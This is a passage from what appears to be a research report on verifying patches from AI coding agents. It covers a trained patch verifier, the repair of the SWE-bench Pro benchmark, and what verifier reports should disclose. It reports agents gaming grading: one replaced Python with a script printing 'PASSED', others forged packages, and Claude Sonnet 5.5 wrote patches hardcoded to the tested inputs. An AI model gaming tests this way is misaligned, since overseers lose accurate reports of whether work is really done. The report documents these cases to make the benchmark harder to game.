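|---|---|---|
| None | 30.0% | 68.0% |
| Imitating past attempts | 27.0% | 72.0% |
| Then rewarding correct patches only | 22.0% | 74.0% |
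| Then rewarding correct patches and good tests | 12.6% | 80.0% |

The better tests also improved patch selection. When Mohsin and colleagues kept the original model's patches and replaced only its verifier, the share of issues resolved rose from 31.9% to 36.5%. These 270 issues weren't in the training data, but the researchers had studied them while designing the method, so the result may be somewhat too high.

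The trained model was better at catching the kinds of mistakes it had trained on. It rejected 91% of variants made with familiar kinds of changes, 84% of those made with new kinds and 79% of those written by a model not used in training. It rejected 74% of the wrong patches that other models had written while trying to fix the issue. A selector mostly faces mistakes of this last kind, so an error rate measured on artificial variants would be too low.

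### Repairing SWE-bench Pro

Dan and colleagues repaired SWE-bench Pro, where some tests rejected good patches and others accepted bad ones. They used two automatic audits to find suspicious tasks. In the first, an agent compared each task's instructions with its tests and reference patch. In the second, strong coding agents attempted every task, and a model looked for reasonable patches that the tests had rejected. The second audit found 39 suspicious tasks that the first had missed. OpenAI similarly observed in its own audit that better models make flaws in a benchmark easier to find.

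The audits flagged 200 tasks, and 23 software engineers spent 404 hours reviewing them, or about two hours per task. When the problem was in the instructions, the engineers edited them. For example, one task required an application to appear as "Sample", but the instructions implied "Sample.app", so they added the missing rule. When the problem was in the tests, they usually removed the task, because changing a test to match the instructions would change what the benchmark measures.

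A second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the reference patch, then solved each task from the edited instructions. The team kept an edit only if this solution passed the hidden tests. This step adds a correct patch written independently of the reference, which the two-sided check lacks.

Dan and colleagues also changed how the benchmark grades patches. The old system ran the tests in the same environment the agent had used, so an agent could get full marks without editing any code by replacing Python with a script that printed "PASSED". The new system applies the patch to a clean copy of the project. During the trials, some agents forged software packages that they couldn't download, and their patches passed in the old environment but failed in the clean one.

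The team repaired 391 of the 731 tasks and removed 89. Probably fewer than those 480 tasks had wrong grades, since for 223 of the repaired tasks the only task-specific change was to grading files, such as a script that had run far more tests than necessary. Claude Opus 5 resolved 99.4% of the 642 tasks in the new version.

Yet Rajan later attacked these same tasks with Claude Sonnet 5.5, which hacked 23 of the 100 in the sample. One patch was supposed to rewrite search queries but contained only a table of the 16 queries in the tests. Another added a security option that rejected only the two arguments used in the tests. Given the sample size, this attacker could plausibly hack anywhere from 16% to 32% of the tasks.

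The repair did much more to prevent false rejections than false acceptances. The engineers didn't write new tests, so they removed 33 tasks with weak tests and strengthened the tests for only one, by adding a single check. Finally, the team confirmed that every reference patch passes and that an empty patch fails, but an empty patch is the easiest wrong patch to reject. Rajan's pipeline later generated tests that reject the wrong patches on all 23 tasks and still accept the reference solutions.

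### What a report on a verifier should state

A report on a scorer should give its false-positive rate, its false-negative rate and the share of candidates that were correct, because the chance that an accepted patch is correct depends on all three. For the verifier that Mohsin and colleagues trained, that chance is 86% if half the candidates are correct and 41% if one in ten is.

If the verifier gives probabilities, the report should include how well they are calibrated on patches like those it will have to judge. A count of tests passed also needs calibration, because a patch that passes eight of ten generated tests doesn't necessarily have an 80% chance of being correct. That chance has to be estimated by checking how often such patches are correct.

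Along with the rates, readers need to know which models wrote the candidate patches, whether the verifier trained on similar ones and how the researchers chose the tasks. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote a test that separated the faulty code from the reference patch on 87.8% of the tasks that Tao and colleagues used, but on only 59.3% of the harder tasks that Lu and colleagues chose.

Finally, the report should state who or what decided which patches were correct. Mohsin and colleagues took their labels from official tests, so their error rates measure agreement with those tests. Rajan's labels for the SWE-smith patches came from models. When people do the labelling, the report should also state how they chose the patches. According to *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, Wang and colleagues hand-checked a sample drawn only from patches that behaved differently from the reference,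 so the sample's error rate doesn't apply to all passing patches.
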